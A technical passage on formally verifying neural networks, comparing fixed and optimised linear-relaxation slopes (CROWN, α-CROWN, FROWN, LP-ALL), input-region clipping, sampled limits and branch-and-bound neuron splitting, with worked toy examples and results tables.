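A plot of one bound can't show how often the improvement changes the verdict. Wang and colleagues provide better evidence on this, from seven image classifiers with 200 test images each. They solved the linear programme with limits from three sources and also ran joint optimisation without any solver. These are the verified accuracies on three of the networks:

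| Network | LP, limits from equal slopes | LP, limits from CROWN | LP, jointly optimised limits | Joint optimisation alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (CNN-A-Adv) | 0.5% | 3.5% | 14.0% | 14.0% |
| Photographs (CNN-A-Mix) | 19.0% | 24.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| Photographs (CNN-B-Adv) | 14.5% | 21.5% | 21.5% | 21.5% |

On all seven networks, joint optimisation certified the same share of images as the linear programme with the same limits. It took 1.6 to 5.5 seconds per image, while the solver took 40 to 1,451. Replacing CROWN's limits with the optimised ones raised the certified share by 10.5 percentage points on the digit network, but by at most one point on any of the six photograph networks.

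### How many slopes there are

Every hidden neuron has a lower and an upper bound, and each bound can have its own slope for every unstable neuron in the earlier layers. For L layers of width d, Wang and colleagues put the number of slopes on the order of L²d². They reduce this to the order of L²d by letting all the neurons in a layer share one set of slopes. *Fast and Complete* uses one set for the whole network, which has on the order of Ld slopes.

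Suppose a network has five hidden layers of 1,000 neurons, all unstable. Using separate slopes for every bound on a hidden neuron requires 20 million slopes. Sharing slopes within each layer reduces this to 20,000, and using a single set for the whole network reduces it to 5,000.

Sharing forces neurons with different needs to compromise. The second hidden layer of Score C contains two neurons, with pre-activations h1 + h2 and y. If both lower limits use the same slope α for h1 and h2, back-substitution gives

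h1 + h2 ≥ −2α, and y ≥ 0.3 − 2·|α − 0.25|.

The first limit is best at α = 0 and the second at α = 0.25. Proving that y is stable requires α to be at least 0.1, which lowers the limit on h1 + h2 to -0.2 or less. So whatever the value of α, one of the two neurons looks unstable, although both are always on. In this case the verifier can use the interval limit of 0 for h1 + h2 instead, but interval limits in deeper layers are usually too loose to help.

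Wang and colleagues report that sharing fewer slopes than *Fast and Complete* does gave tighter bounds and better overall performance. They also credit their generally better implementation, so it is unclear how much the extra slopes alone helped.

Sharing slopes also means that some limits improve at the expense of others. In a joint search, the gradient of the final bound gives more weight to the limits that affect the output most. With separate slopes, the limits do not compete and a tighter limit never lowers the LP bound, so a verifier could in principle optimise each limit on its own, layer by layer, and do at least as well as a joint search.

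### Why non-convexity cannot produce a false certificate

The joint problem is non-convex even when the output's own slopes give a concave function. One example is Score C with the output's slopes at 0 and y's two slopes kept equal. As y's slopes go from 0.5 to 0.75 to 1, its lower limit from back-substitution goes from -0.2 to -0.7 to -1.2, and the bound on Score C goes from -0.083 to -0.35 to -0.55. If the bound were concave in these slopes, its value at 0.75 would be at least -0.317, the average of its values at 0.5 and 1. The curvature comes from the chord's slope, u/(u − l), which is not linear in l.

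The search can also get stuck. Suppose a verifier starts y's slopes at 1, as the adaptive rule does here, and keeps the better of two lower limits, -1.2 from back-substitution and -0.2 from interval propagation. It keeps -0.2, which doesn't depend on the slopes, so the gradient with respect to them is zero and the bound on Score C stays at -0.083.

A local optimum may give a loose bound, but the bound is still valid, because any slopes between 0 and 1 give valid bounds on both the hidden neurons and the output. The verifier may therefore fail to prove a property that holds, but any proof it finds is correct.

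### When to recompute the limits

Joint optimisation takes a lot of computation inside branch and bound, where a verifier may have to bound hundreds of thousands of subproblems. Wang and colleagues found that recomputing the limits on all the hidden neurons for every subproblem was too slow on their networks. They instead optimise the limits once, before any splitting, and afterwards update only those of the neurons they split. This loosens the bounds but lets the verifier examine many more subproblems in the same time.

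They also measured the effect of this single round of joint optimisation on 100 properties for each of three photograph classifiers. It cut the average time from 140 to 118 seconds on one network and from 91 to 78 on another. On the third, which was easy to verify, the average rose from 5.2 to 5.7 seconds, even though the number of subproblems fell from 100 to 41. The share of properties that timed out stayed the same on all three.

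### Clipping with constraints the verifier already has

Bounds on hidden neurons computed before any splitting become needlessly loose as the search proceeds, because each subproblem covers only part of the perturbation set. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) tightens these bounds without repeating back-substitution. It saves the linear functions that bound each hidden neuron and minimises or maximises them again over a smaller set of inputs.

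Linear constraints from earlier steps define this smaller set. If a subproblem assumes that a neuron is on, every input in the subproblem must make the neuron's linear upper bound at least 0. The output's lower bound a·x + k provides another constraint. The property already holds wherever this bound is positive, so only inputs with a·x + k ≤ 0 still need to be checked.

For Score C, the second kind can prove the property without optimising y's slopes, depending on which lower bound for y was saved. With y in [-0.2, 2.8] and the output's slopes at 0, the linear bound is (7/15)·x1 + 23/60. This is positive whenever x1 is above about -0.82, so only a thin strip on the left of the square remains unproved. Suppose the saved lower bound for y came from zero slopes, y ≥ −0.5·x1 + 0.3. Its minimum is -0.2 over the whole square but 0.71 over the strip. So y is always on in the strip, and Score C equals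 0.5·x1 + 0.55 there, which is positive and proves the property. If the saved bound came from equal slopes instead, y ≥ 0.5·x1 + 0.3, its minimum is at the left edge, inside the strip. Clipping then improves only y's upper limit, and the bound on Score C rises from -0.083 to -0.054, which is not enough to prove the property.

Relaxed clipping, one of Zhou and colleagues' two versions of this step, finds the smallest box that contains the remaining inputs. It uses a closed formula for each coordinate and constraint, then re-evaluates all the saved bounds over that box. In one of their networks, with hidden layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 neurons, this can take 0.3 seconds per subproblem, compared with 10 seconds for a new round of back-substitution.

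A box can be a poor fit for the remaining inputs. Suppose a subproblem assumes that h1 is off, so x1 + x2 ≤ 0. Both x1 and x2 can still take any value from -1 to 1, so relaxed clipping leaves the square unchanged. A neuron with pre-activation 2·x1 + x2 would keep its upper limit of 3. Complete clipping instead gives the constraint a multiplier β ≥ 0 and bounds the neuron by

maximum over the square of 2·x1 + x2 − β·(x1 + x2) = |2 − β| + |1 − β|.

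Any β between 1 and 2 gives 1, the neuron's true maximum on this half of the square. With one constraint, the dual function is piecewise linear, with breakpoints where an input's coefficient is zero. Sorting the breakpoints and finding where the slope changes sign gives the exact optimum in O(n log n) time for n inputs. With several constraints, the algorithm adjusts one multiplier at a time. The result is valid even if the algorithm stops early, because of weak duality.

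This special-purpose method is much faster than a general solver. On one collision-avoidance property, a round of clipping took 0.0028 seconds on average. A standard solver limited to ten iterations took 2.47 seconds and had a similar mean error (0.0007, compared with 0.00085 for clipping). A solver designed for graphics processors, also limited to ten iterations, returned no usable bound in 48% of calls.

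Complete clipping still runs separately for each neuron, so the verifier must choose which neurons to refine. Zhou and colleagues rank the unstable neurons by multiplying the chord's height at z = 0, which is −l·u/(u − l), by the size of the neuron's coefficient when that coefficient is negative. In Score C with y in [-0.2, 2.8], this selects y, which scores about 0.19. Both h1 and h2 score 0 because their coefficients are positive.

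On a benchmark of small photographs in 200 classes, refining the 20 highest-scoring neurons in each layer took 15.1 seconds per property. Choosing 20 at random took 18.1 seconds, and refining every neuron took 22.7 seconds. Refining every neuron left the fewest subproblems, 278 on average compared with 342 for the top 20, but the extra refinement took more time than it saved. On a small control network, however, refining every neuron was fastest.

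The gains over the α,β-CROWN verifier without clipping also depend on the task. These are the results of complete clipping on three benchmarks where the verifier splits the input region:

| Benchmark | Subproblems, in millions | Total time | Properties verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of neural controllers | 142.3 → 5.3 | 115 → 84 s | 40 → 40 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 7.2 → 1.5 | 281 → 169 s | 138 → 139 |
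| Neural networks in computer systems | 4.4 → 2.1 | 1,581 → 2,846 s | 194 → 194 |

In the last row, complete clipping halved the number of subproblems but nearly doubled the time. Relaxed clipping was faster there, at 1,166 seconds. The largest practical gain was on two stability proofs for simulated quadrotor drones, which the verifier could not finish in three days without clipping. With complete clipping, it finished them in about 22 and 29 hours. The gains were smaller on image classifiers, where the verifier splits neurons instead. It verified 126 properties rather than 119 on one benchmark, and 140 rather than 135 on another.

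### Limits from random samples

Another way to get tight limits is to run the network on many random inputs and record the smallest and largest pre-activation of each neuron. Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli (2025), in *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification*, use these limits in ordinary back-substitution and call the method PT-LiRPA. Sampled limits always lie inside the neuron's true range, so they are at least as narrow as any valid limits. But they usually miss part of that range, which makes them invalid, so the final bound holds only with some probability.

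The simpler of the method's two guarantees is that, after n ≥ ln(1 − ψ)/ln(R) random samples, at least a fraction R of further random inputs will keep the neuron within a sampled limit, with confidence ψ. For R = 0.999 and ψ = 0.99, this requires 4,603 samples. The formula is correct for one limit at a time, but Marzari and colleagues apply it to a neuron's lower and upper limits together, where the same number of samples gives a confidence of only about 94%.

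Even with full confidence, a statement about 99.9% of the inputs would not rule out an attack, because harmful inputs can occupy a tiny part of the perturbation set. The problem is worse in high dimensions. For example, suppose a neuron adds up 784 pixels, each of which can change by up to ε. An attacker can change its pre-activation by 784ε by moving every pixel as far as possible in the same direction, but the largest change among 10,000 random inputs is typically about 62ε.

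The stronger guarantee covers all inputs. It requires widening each sampled limit by an amount that depends on the gap between the two most extreme values observed and on the estimated shape of the distribution's tail. If each limit fails with probability at most p, both limits hold for all m neurons with probability at least 1 − 2mp. For 3,172 neurons and 99% confidence, p must be below about 1.6 in a million, and smaller values of p widen the limits. The guarantee also assumes that the sample's extreme values follow a particular limiting distribution, which may not hold for samples of practical size when there are hundreds of inputs.

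Marzari and colleagues work through a network with two inputs and four hidden neurons, whose true minimum is -33. CROWN gives a lower bound of -42. PT-LiRPA, with widened limits from 10,000 samples, gives -34.9, which is much tighter and, in this case, valid. But two of the widened upper limits, 6.99 and 19.92, are still below the neurons' true maxima of 7 and 20.

On image classifiers, with a stated confidence of at least 99%, PT-LiRPA certified perturbations up to 3.31 and 2.26 times as large as earlier probabilistic methods did, and up to 3.62 times as large as worst-case verifiers did. The last comparison is between a probabilistic guarantee and a worst-case one. Marzari and colleagues present their method as a complement to formal verification, for properties that exact tools fail to resolve.

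## Measuring what optimisation gains over fixed slopes

Optimising the slopes never lowers a bound, as long as the verifier keeps the best value it finds. Only experiments can show how much it raises the bound and how often the higher bound turns a failed proof into a successful one. In published comparisons, the gain ranges from no extra proofs to at least twice as many. This range is due partly to differences between the networks and partly to how the researchers set up the comparisons.

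### What has to stay the same

Both methods should bound the same network on the same inputs, with the same radius and rival classes. The measured gain also depends on which fixed rule is the baseline. CROWN's adaptive rule already gives tighter bounds than equal slopes on trained networks, so a gain measured from equal slopes includes some improvement that needs no optimisation.

The comparison should also use the same program. LeCates and Wu ran α-CROWN with 20 iterations and a step size of 0.5 in both Luna and auto_LiRPA. Neither tool used fixed slopes, so the test isolates the effect of the implementation. In the table below, width is the average gap between an output's upper and lower limits. An instance counts as finished if the tool returned bounds within 300 seconds, whether or not those bounds settled the property.

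| Benchmark (on CPUs) | Width, Luna / auto_LiRPA | Average time | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 867.42 / 882.90 | 1.41 / 6.19 s | 184 / 184 of 184 |
| Approximated controllers | 43.44 / 48.53 | 2.96 / 6.59 s | 60 / 60 of 60 |
| Photographs in 100 classes | 4.63 / 4.62 | 44.88 / 136.59 s | 170 / 100 of 200 |
| Metaroom (image classifiers) | 0.16 / 0.16 | 1.68 / 5.30 s | 100 / 95 of 100 |
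| Sentence classifiers | 18.82 / 18.82 | 0.47 / 5.10 s | 1,046 / 1,046 of 1,046 |

On the approximated controllers, Luna's bounds were about 10% narrower than auto_LiRPA's, although both tools ran the same method for the same number of steps. This is possibly because Luna also optimises the limits on hidden neurons and never replaces a limit with a looser one, whereas auto_LiRPA keeps these limits fixed by default. Researchers who ran fixed slopes in one tool and optimised slopes in the other could mistake this difference for a gain from optimisation.

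Comparing running times requires similar care. auto_LiRPA takes about 4.8 seconds to start and Luna about 0.5, which accounts for nearly all of the difference in their running times on the sentence classifiers. Differences in hardware can distort a comparison even more.

The average widths above cover only the instances that both tools finished, and excluding timeouts in this way can leave out the instances with the loosest bounds. On GPUs, both tools finished all 100 Metaroom instances, and the average widths rose from 0.16 to 12.78 for Luna and to 13.17 for auto_LiRPA. The five instances that auto_LiRPA could not finish on CPUs probably account for almost all of that increase.

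### Bound, radius and verified accuracy

Researchers measure the gain by the size of the certified bound, the largest certified radius, or verified accuracy at a fixed radius. The same improvement can look very different depending on the measure. One example is Score A on the square around (0, 0) as its radius varies, where the true minimum stays 0.3.

| Radius | Adaptive rule | Optimised slopes | Gain in the bound | Certified by |
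|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.15 | both |
| 1 | -1.2 | 0.3 | 1.5 | optimised slopes only |
| 3 | -5.2 | -0.2 | 5.0 | neither |

Optimisation improves the bound most at radius 3, but this does not change the verdict. Beyond radius 1, the neuron h3 is also unstable, and its chord loosens both bounds. Optimisation raises the certified radius elevenfold, from 0.2 to 2.2. It improves verified accuracy by one certified input at radius 1 and does not change it at the other two radii.

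The size of the bound is the hardest of these to interpret because it depends on the scale of the scores. Multiplying the last layer's weights and constants by ten multiplies every bound by ten, but makes no input easier or harder to certify. The certified radius does not depend on this scale. Verifiers usually find it by binary search.

A certificate at one radius covers every smaller radius, so verified accuracy at ε is essentially the share of inputs that are correctly classified and have a certified radius of at least ε. If optimisation raises every certified radius by 10%, it adds certificates at ε only for inputs whose old radius was between about 0.91ε and ε, and a data set may contain many such inputs or none.

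### The limit that Salman and colleagues measured

Before α-CROWN existed, Salman and colleagues measured how much any method of this kind could gain. They solved the linear programmes exactly on a cluster of 1,000 machines, and their experiments took more than 22 CPU-years. They compared three methods:

- LP-GREEDY uses Wong and Kolter's fixed slopes for both the hidden neurons and the output.
- LP-LAST keeps LP-GREEDY's limits on the hidden neurons but solves the final linear programme exactly.
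- LP-ALL also solves a linear programme for each limit of every hidden neuron, layer by layer.

Because the best slopes can match a linear programme's optimum, the difference between LP-GREEDY and LP-LAST is the most that optimising the output's slopes could gain. Tightening the hidden limits accounts for the further gain from LP-LAST to LP-ALL. α-CROWN cannot exceed LP-ALL, even if it also optimises the hidden limits.

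Score C shows why the two steps need separate accounts. With equal slopes as the fixed rule, and the interval limit of 0 for h1 + h2 throughout, the bounds are:

| Method | Limits on y | Bound on Score C |
|---|---|---|
| LP-GREEDY | [-0.2, 2.8] | -0.15 |
| LP-LAST | [-0.2, 2.8] | -0.083 |
| LP-ALL | [0.3, 2.8] | 0.05 |

Two thirds of the total gain comes from the hidden limits. Comparing only the first and last rows could not separate this gain from the effect of the output's slopes.

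In their main experiment, Salman and colleagues measured robust error on the MNIST test set of handwritten digits. Robust error is the share of images that the network misclassifies under at least one allowed perturbation. Successful attacks give a lower bound on it, and certificates give an upper bound, which is 100% minus the verified accuracy. They also ran an integer-programming solver, which represents each unstable neuron's on or off state exactly, with a time limit of one hour. Where the solver ran out of time, the table gives the remaining range.

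| Training | ε | Ordinary error | PGD attack | Integer programming | LP-ALL | LP-GREEDY |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 0.03 | 1.53% | 4.17% | 4.18–5.78% | 10.04% | 13.40% |
| Adversarial | 0.05 | 1.62% | 6.06% | 6.11–11.38% | 23.29% | 33.09% |
| Adversarial | 0.1 | 3.33% | 15.86% | 16.25–34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| Adversarial, one hidden layer | 0.1 | 4.18% | 11.51% | 14.36–30.81% | 60.14% | 67.50% |
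| Normal | 0.02 | 2.05% | 10.06% | 10.16–13.48% | 26.41% | 35.11% |
| Normal | 0.03 | 2.05% | 20.37% | 20.43–48.67% | 65.70% | 75.85% |
| Normal | 0.05 | 2.05% | 53.37% | 53.37–94.04% | 97.95% | 99.39% |
| With the relaxation | 0.1 | 4.09% | 13.39% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |
| With the relaxation | 0.2 | 15.72% | 33.85% | 36.33% | 37.50% | 41.67% |
| With the relaxation | 0.3 | 39.22% | 57.29% | 59.85% | 60.17% | 66.85% |
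| With the relaxation | 0.4 | 67.97% | 81.85% | 83.17% | 83.62% | 87.89% |

The network in the fourth row has one hidden layer of 500 neurons. The others, which the paper calls MLP-B, have two layers of 100 neurons each. Adversarial training uses PGD attacks as training examples, while training with the relaxation minimises a loss computed from Wong and Kolter's bound.

For the adversarially trained MLP-B at ε = 0.1, LP-ALL certified 38.41% of the images and LP-GREEDY 28.66%. PGD found attacks on 15.86%, so almost half of the images remained undecided. Integer programming proved that the true error is at most 34.37%, so the relaxation, rather than a weak attack, accounts for at least 27 of the 46 percentage points between LP-ALL's upper bound on the error and PGD's lower bound.

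The robust-error experiment did not include LP-LAST, so it cannot separate the effect of the output's slopes from that of the hidden limits. A second experiment included LP-LAST and measured certified radii on ten images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. On MNIST, the radius at which PGD succeeded was 1.5 to 5 times the certified radius for normally and adversarially trained networks, and less than 1.5 times for networks trained with the relaxation. On CIFAR-10, the ratio was between 1.5 and 2 for every model. Neither LP-LAST nor LP-ALL improved on LP-GREEDY enough to close the gap. Ten images are a small sample, but the pattern agrees with the robust-error results, and randomly initialised networks gave similar results.

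Salman and colleagues concluded that faster or better layer-by-layer relaxations would not lead to tight verification. Their results support this well for the normally and adversarially trained networks, where the best possible relaxation of this kind still left large gaps. The conclusion is less convincing for the networks trained with the relaxation, where LP-ALL removed 6.68 of the 7 percentage points by which LP-GREEDY overestimated the true error at ε = 0.3. Salman and colleagues point out that error rates are high at such radii, which makes the tighter bound less useful.

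### Optimising CROWN's lines directly

In the same year, Lyu and colleagues tested FROWN, a method that optimises the lines around each activation by projected gradient descent. They first proved that if each neuron has one lower and one upper line, and all the calculations use the same lines, CROWN's formula already solves its linear programme exactly. A solver can then improve the bound only by using different or additional lines.

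FROWN drops the requirement to share lines, so each hidden neuron's limits can use lines chosen for that neuron. As with LP-ALL, part of FROWN's gain comes from tighter hidden limits. The solver it was compared with also bounded every hidden neuron, using both lower lines of the triangle for ReLU networks. To make the times comparable, FROWN ran on the same type of CPU as the solver, although it can use a graphics processor.

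The table gives average certified ℓ∞ radii for classifiers of faults in electric drives and for digit classifiers:

| Network | CROWN | FROWN | Solver | Time per image, FROWN / solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drives, 4 layers of 20, ReLU | 0.2019 | 0.2247 (+11%) | 0.2269 (+12%) | 0.35 / 0.96 s |
| Drives, 8 layers of 20, ReLU | 0.2094 | 0.2365 (+13%) | 0.2526 (+21%) | 1.81 / 4.19 s |
| Drives, 12 layers of 20, ReLU | 0.1996 | 0.2496 (+25%) | 0.2740 (+37%) | 4.39 / 9.46 s |
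| Drives, 12 layers of 20, sigmoid | 0.0782 | 0.1510 (+93%) | 0.1081 (+38%) | 8.71 / 152.91 s |
| Digits, 5 layers of 20, ReLU | 0.0261 | 0.0278 (+7%) | 0.0287 (+10%) | 1.26 / 11.93 s |
| Digits, 20 layers of 20, ReLU | 0.0183 | 0.0240 (+31%) | 0.0245 (+34%) | 43.31 / 199.40 s |
| Digits, 5 layers of 100, ReLU | 0.0261 | 0.0276 (+6%) | 0.0278 (+7%) | 10.42 / 446.07 s |
| Digits, 7 layers of 100, ReLU | 0.0241 | 0.0258 (+7%) | no result | 44.94 / over 10,000 s |

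On the ReLU networks where the solver finished, FROWN achieved 63 to 91% of the solver's gain and was 2 to 43 times faster. On the sigmoid network, FROWN beat the solver. It could choose any valid tangent, while the solver used at most three lines on each side of the curve.

The networks above are small. On larger CIFAR-10 networks, with 2,048 neurons per layer, the solver was too slow to use. FROWN raised the certified ℓ∞ radius of the ReLU networks by 4.1% with four layers, 1.0% with six and 8.8% with eight, and that of sigmoid networks of the same sizes by 18 to 38%. The largest published percentages therefore come from sigmoid networks, where CROWN's fixed tangents leave more room for improvement, and they are poor predictors of the gains on ReLU networks.

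In some sigmoid tests, including one with an ℓ2 ball, the solver certified smaller radii than plain CROWN, even though extra lines should never loosen the bound when the problem is solved exactly. Lyu and colleagues suspect that the solver did not always converge and that the random selection of images added noise. Their averages are therefore better evidence of large differences than of small ones.

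### Two tests from 2026

*Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions* (2026) introduces SLiR, a way of building adjustable lines for many activation functions, and compares it with α-CROWN by counting the properties certified before and after optimisation. Each method first computed bounds from its starting lines, then ran 20 gradient steps for each output bound. α-CROWN's count rose from 27 to 33 in one setting and from 10 to 20 in another.

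SLiR started with tighter lines than α-CROWN and gained less from optimisation, rising from 29 to 31 verified properties in one setting and from 16 to 21 in the other. A more exact version of SLiR rose from 29 to 33 in the first setting and did the same as the standard version in the second. After optimisation, the best results of SLiR and α-CROWN differed by at most one property in either setting. α-CROWN was much faster at the start, because SLiR must first fit its lines to the activation function. The gain from optimisation therefore depends heavily on the rule that sets the starting lines, and looks larger when that rule is weak.

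In the second test, optimisation did not change the number of certificates. Le and colleagues compared α-CROWN with DeepPoly's fixed slopes on their network for images sent by radio. They tried to certify that the average pixel error, which can be at most 1, does not exceed a given threshold. They took one image from each of ten classes at five noise levels and checked each bound against seven thresholds between 0.25 and 0.40. They also described the radio channel in two ways. The interval encoding lets every received symbol vary independently, while the structural encoding accounts for the single phase error that all the symbols share.

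| Method | Certified, interval encoding | Certified, structural encoding | Time per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepPoly | 19 of 350 | 192 of 350 | 0.10 s |
| α-CROWN | 19 of 350 | 192 of 350 | 0.11 s |

α-CROWN's first pass, which is the same as DeepPoly's, produced all 211 certificates. The search stops as soon as the bound meets the threshold, which is why the times are so close. On the other 489 cases, further optimisation never met the threshold. The thresholds are only 0.025 apart, so optimisation cannot have lowered any bound within their range by much more than that.

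This is weaker evidence against optimised slopes because the algorithm in the paper adjusts the slopes to raise the output's lower bound, whereas this property depends on the upper bound. If the code does the same, it may have optimised the wrong bound. But that line of the printed algorithm may be only a simplification, since Le and colleagues report that their implementation matches auto_LiRPA's bounds on standard networks.

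Even with that doubt, the experiment is useful for comparing sources of improvement. Changing the description of the channel increased the number of certificates tenfold, because the new description excluded perturbations that the real channel could not produce.

### How training changes the gain

Training affects certification far more than the choice of slopes does. In Salman and colleagues' results at ε = 0.1, replacing the adversarially trained MLP-B with the one trained with the relaxation lowered LP-GREEDY's error from 71.34% to 18.32%. Using LP-ALL instead of LP-GREEDY on the adversarially trained network lowered the error only to 61.59%. The network trained with the relaxation is also slightly more robust, with a true error of 14.45% compared with at least 16.25%, but its ordinary error is somewhat higher, at 4.09% compared with 3.33%.

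Optimisation also gains less on networks trained with the relaxation. Their training loss includes the greedy bound, so training favours weights that make that bound tight. On these networks, LP-ALL improved on the greedy bound by only about one percentage point at ε = 0.1. Integer programming finished within the hour on them, but not on the normally or adversarially trained networks.

Zhu and colleagues tried to tighten the bounds further with two penalties. The first penalises the difference between the certified bound and the real margin. The second worked better, and compares the neurons' values in the relaxed network and the real one at the bound's worst input. The bound and the margin can be close even when the hidden values differ widely, for example when the relaxation gives a ReLU a negative output. Both penalties raised certified accuracy in all their experiments.

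Without such training, Le and colleagues certified no cases for the radio network, whichever method or encoding they used. They had trained it only to rebuild images accurately. When they added a penalty on the Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast the output can change as the input changes, their upper estimate of this constant for the largest network fell from 215.6 to 25.5. At the lowest noise level without phase error, the certified limit on the pixel error fell from above 1, where it guarantees nothing, to 0.08. The penalty also reduced image quality by about 2 decibels.

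Training with a loose bound can still produce a network that is easy to certify. Gowal and colleagues trained networks with interval propagation and achieved the best verified accuracy of the time. Citing this result, Salman and colleagues accept that the limit on relaxations need not prevent people from training certifiable networks. The limit matters most to people certifying an existing network.

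### How depth and radius change it

Depth tends to increase the gain, because looseness builds up from layer to layer. FROWN's improvement on digit networks with 20 neurons per layer rose from 7% with five layers to 31% with twenty layers. The drive networks followed the same trend. The trend was less clear in the wide CIFAR-10 networks, where the six-layer ReLU network gained less than the four-layer one. Lyu and colleagues trained each network separately, so these differences may reflect the weights as well as the depth.

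Deep networks remain harder to certify despite their larger relative gain. With optimised lines, the twenty-layer digit network had a certified radius of 0.0240, below the 0.0261 that plain CROWN gave the five-layer network.

Some architectures avoid most of this build-up. *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation* (2026) studies networks whose linear layers use the absolute values of their weights. α-CROWN's tightness ratio (lower is better) was at most 1.004 at every depth tested, with 20 iterations and a step size of 0.1.

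The effect of the radius is clearest for Salman and colleagues' normally trained network, because they tested the same weights at three radii. LP-ALL certified more images than LP-GREEDY, by 8.70 percentage points at ε = 0.02, 10.15 at 0.03 and only 1.44 at 0.05. The gain is greatest at intermediate radii, as it was for Score A, because fixed slopes already certify most of the robust images at very small radii and even the best slopes certify almost none at large ones. The choice of ε can therefore make optimisation look important or useless.

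The rows for the other two training methods are harder to compare, because each radius has its own network, trained for that radius.

### A small part of the gap, but many extra certificates

The gain from LP-ALL can look small or large, depending on what it is compared with. For the adversarially trained MLP-B at ε = 0.1, PGD and LP-GREEDY together left 55.48% of the 10,000 test images undecided. LP-ALL certified another 975 images. This is 9.75% of the test set and about a sixth of the undecided images, and it increases the number of certified images by a third. Across all eleven rows of the table, LP-ALL resolved between 3% and 71% of the images that PGD and LP-GREEDY had left undecided.

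In 2019, these extra certificates took a long time to compute. Zhu and colleagues cite an earlier finding that linear programming was 34 to 1,523 times slower than Fast-Lin. Wang and colleagues showed, in tests without a solver, that slope optimisation removed most of that extra time.

The number of extra certificates matters more for a verifier that has to settle many properties. The slower exact search can skip each property that α-CROWN proves in a few seconds, and when the fixed slopes already suffice, the only extra work is a check after the first pass. The size of the remaining gap matters more for estimating how robust a network is. Optimised slopes can still give misleading estimates for a normally or adversarially trained network, since LP-ALL's 61.59% was nearly twice the highest possible true error.

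## Splitting neurons when the best slopes are not enough

Joint optimisation brought the lower bound on Score C up to the true minimum, but it cannot improve the bound on Score B, 2.5 − h1 − h2. Score B's bound contains no slopes, and the limits on its neurons are already exact, so every bound in the family is -0.5, while the true minimum is 0.5.

A verifier can get past this limit by treating a neuron's two states as separate cases. h1 equals x1 + x2 where x1 + x2 ≥ 0, and it equals 0 elsewhere, so neither case needs a relaxation of h1. Every input belongs to at least one case, so the lower of the two bounds is valid for the whole square.

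| Case | Linear lower bound | Minimum over the square |
|---|---|---|
| x1 + x2 ≤ 0 | 1.5 − 0.5·(x1 − x2) | 0.5 |
| x1 + x2 ≥ 0 | 1.5 − 1.5·x1 − 0.5·x2 | -0.5 |
| x1 + x2 ≥ 0 and x1 − x2 ≥ 0 | 2.5 − 2·x1 | 0.5 |
| x1 + x2 ≥ 0 and x1 − x2 ≤ 0 | 2.5 − x1 − x2 | 0.5 |

The first split settles only one of its two cases. In the other, the bound is lowest at (1, 1), where h2 is 0 but its chord gives 1. Recomputing the limits on x1 − x2 would not help, because (1, -1) and (-1, 1) both satisfy x1 + x2 ≥ 0, so the range would still be [-2, 2]. The overall bound therefore stays at -0.5 after one split. The second split replaces the unresolved case with the last two rows, and all three cases then have a bound of 0.5.

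### Branch and bound

Repeating this procedure gives branch and bound. The verifier keeps a list of unresolved subproblems, each defined by the split conditions that led to it:

1. Bound the whole problem with optimised slopes. If the bound is positive, stop.
2. Take some subproblems from the list and choose an unstable neuron to split in each.
3. Bound the two halves of each, again with optimised slopes.
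4. Discard every half with a positive bound and put the rest back on the list.
5. Return to step 2 until the list is empty, a counterexample turns up, or the time or memory runs out.

The bounding step can produce counterexamples. Wang and colleagues run the real network on the input that minimises each linear bound, and a negative margin at that input refutes the property.

Verifiers split one subproblem at a time until *Fast and Complete* introduced batches of several hundred. Wang and colleagues used batches of 1,024 on several small networks and up to 4,096 on others, but only 8 on a residual network, a deeper type with skip connections.

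The search can stop at any time and still return a valid bound, which is the lowest bound among the unresolved subproblems. A complete verifier with a short time limit can therefore also serve as an incomplete one. The overall bound may not improve even when the search makes progress. For Score B, it stayed at -0.5 after the first split, even though that split settled half of the square.

A verifier can also split the inputs instead of the neurons. Cutting the range of x1 at 0 and at 0.5 divides Score B's square into three boxes, whose bounds are about 1.17, 0.7 and 0.1. This also proves the property with three cases, though the overall bound is 0.1 instead of 0.5. Input splitting works well for networks with few inputs, such as the collision-avoidance networks. *Fast and Complete* cites an earlier finding that the computation it needs grows exponentially with the number of inputs, which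 makes it a poor choice for images.

### Which neuron to split

Because the number of subproblems can grow exponentially, the order of the splits matters. For Score C, suppose y keeps its interval limits of [-0.2, 4.8], which give a bound of -0.11. Splitting h1 leaves the bound at -0.11 in both halves, even with the best slopes, but splitting y proves the property without further splits. If y is on, the terms in h1 and h2 cancel and the bound is 0.05. If y is off, Score C is h1 + h2 + 0.85, which is at least 0.85.

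A widely used rule, BaBSR, gives each unstable neuron a score that estimates how much splitting it would raise the bound, and splits the neuron with the highest score. The estimate takes little compute but can be wrong. Filtered smart branching (FSB) uses BaBSR's scores only to make a shortlist. It then tries each split on the list, bounds the two halves, and picks the neuron that improves the bound most. On Score C, this trial would show that y is the better choice.

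Neither rule affects soundness. A bad choice produces more subproblems, but all their bounds are still valid.

### Why plain back-substitution ignores the split condition

Splitting a neuron gives the verifier an exact formula for the neuron and a constraint on the inputs in each case. In the case x1 − x2 ≥ 0, h2 equals x1 − x2, and the inputs with x1 − x2 < 0 no longer matter. Plain back-substitution uses the formula but not the constraint, because it still minimises the final linear function over the whole square.

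This can make the bound worse after a split, as it does for the output h2 + 0.3. The true minimum is 0.3, and the slope α2 = 0 gives this value before any split. In the case x1 − x2 ≥ 0, the verifier replaces h2 with x1 − x2 and minimises x1 − x2 + 0.3 over the whole square. The bound drops to -1.7, which is reached at (-1, 1), a point that belongs to the other case. The problem did not arise for Score B because the worst input in each of its three final cases satisfies that case's conditions.

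A linear-programming solver avoids this problem because it can add x1 − x2 ≥ 0 to its list of constraints. Back-substitution can do the same with a Lagrange multiplier. For any β ≥ 0, subtracting β(x1 − x2) cannot raise the output at an input that satisfies the condition, so

h2 + 0.3 ≥ (1 − β)·(x1 − x2) + 0.3 throughout the case.

The minimum over the square is 0.3 − 2·|1 − β|. With β = 0 this is the old bound of −1.7, and with β = 1 it is the true minimum of 0.3.

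### The β-CROWN bound

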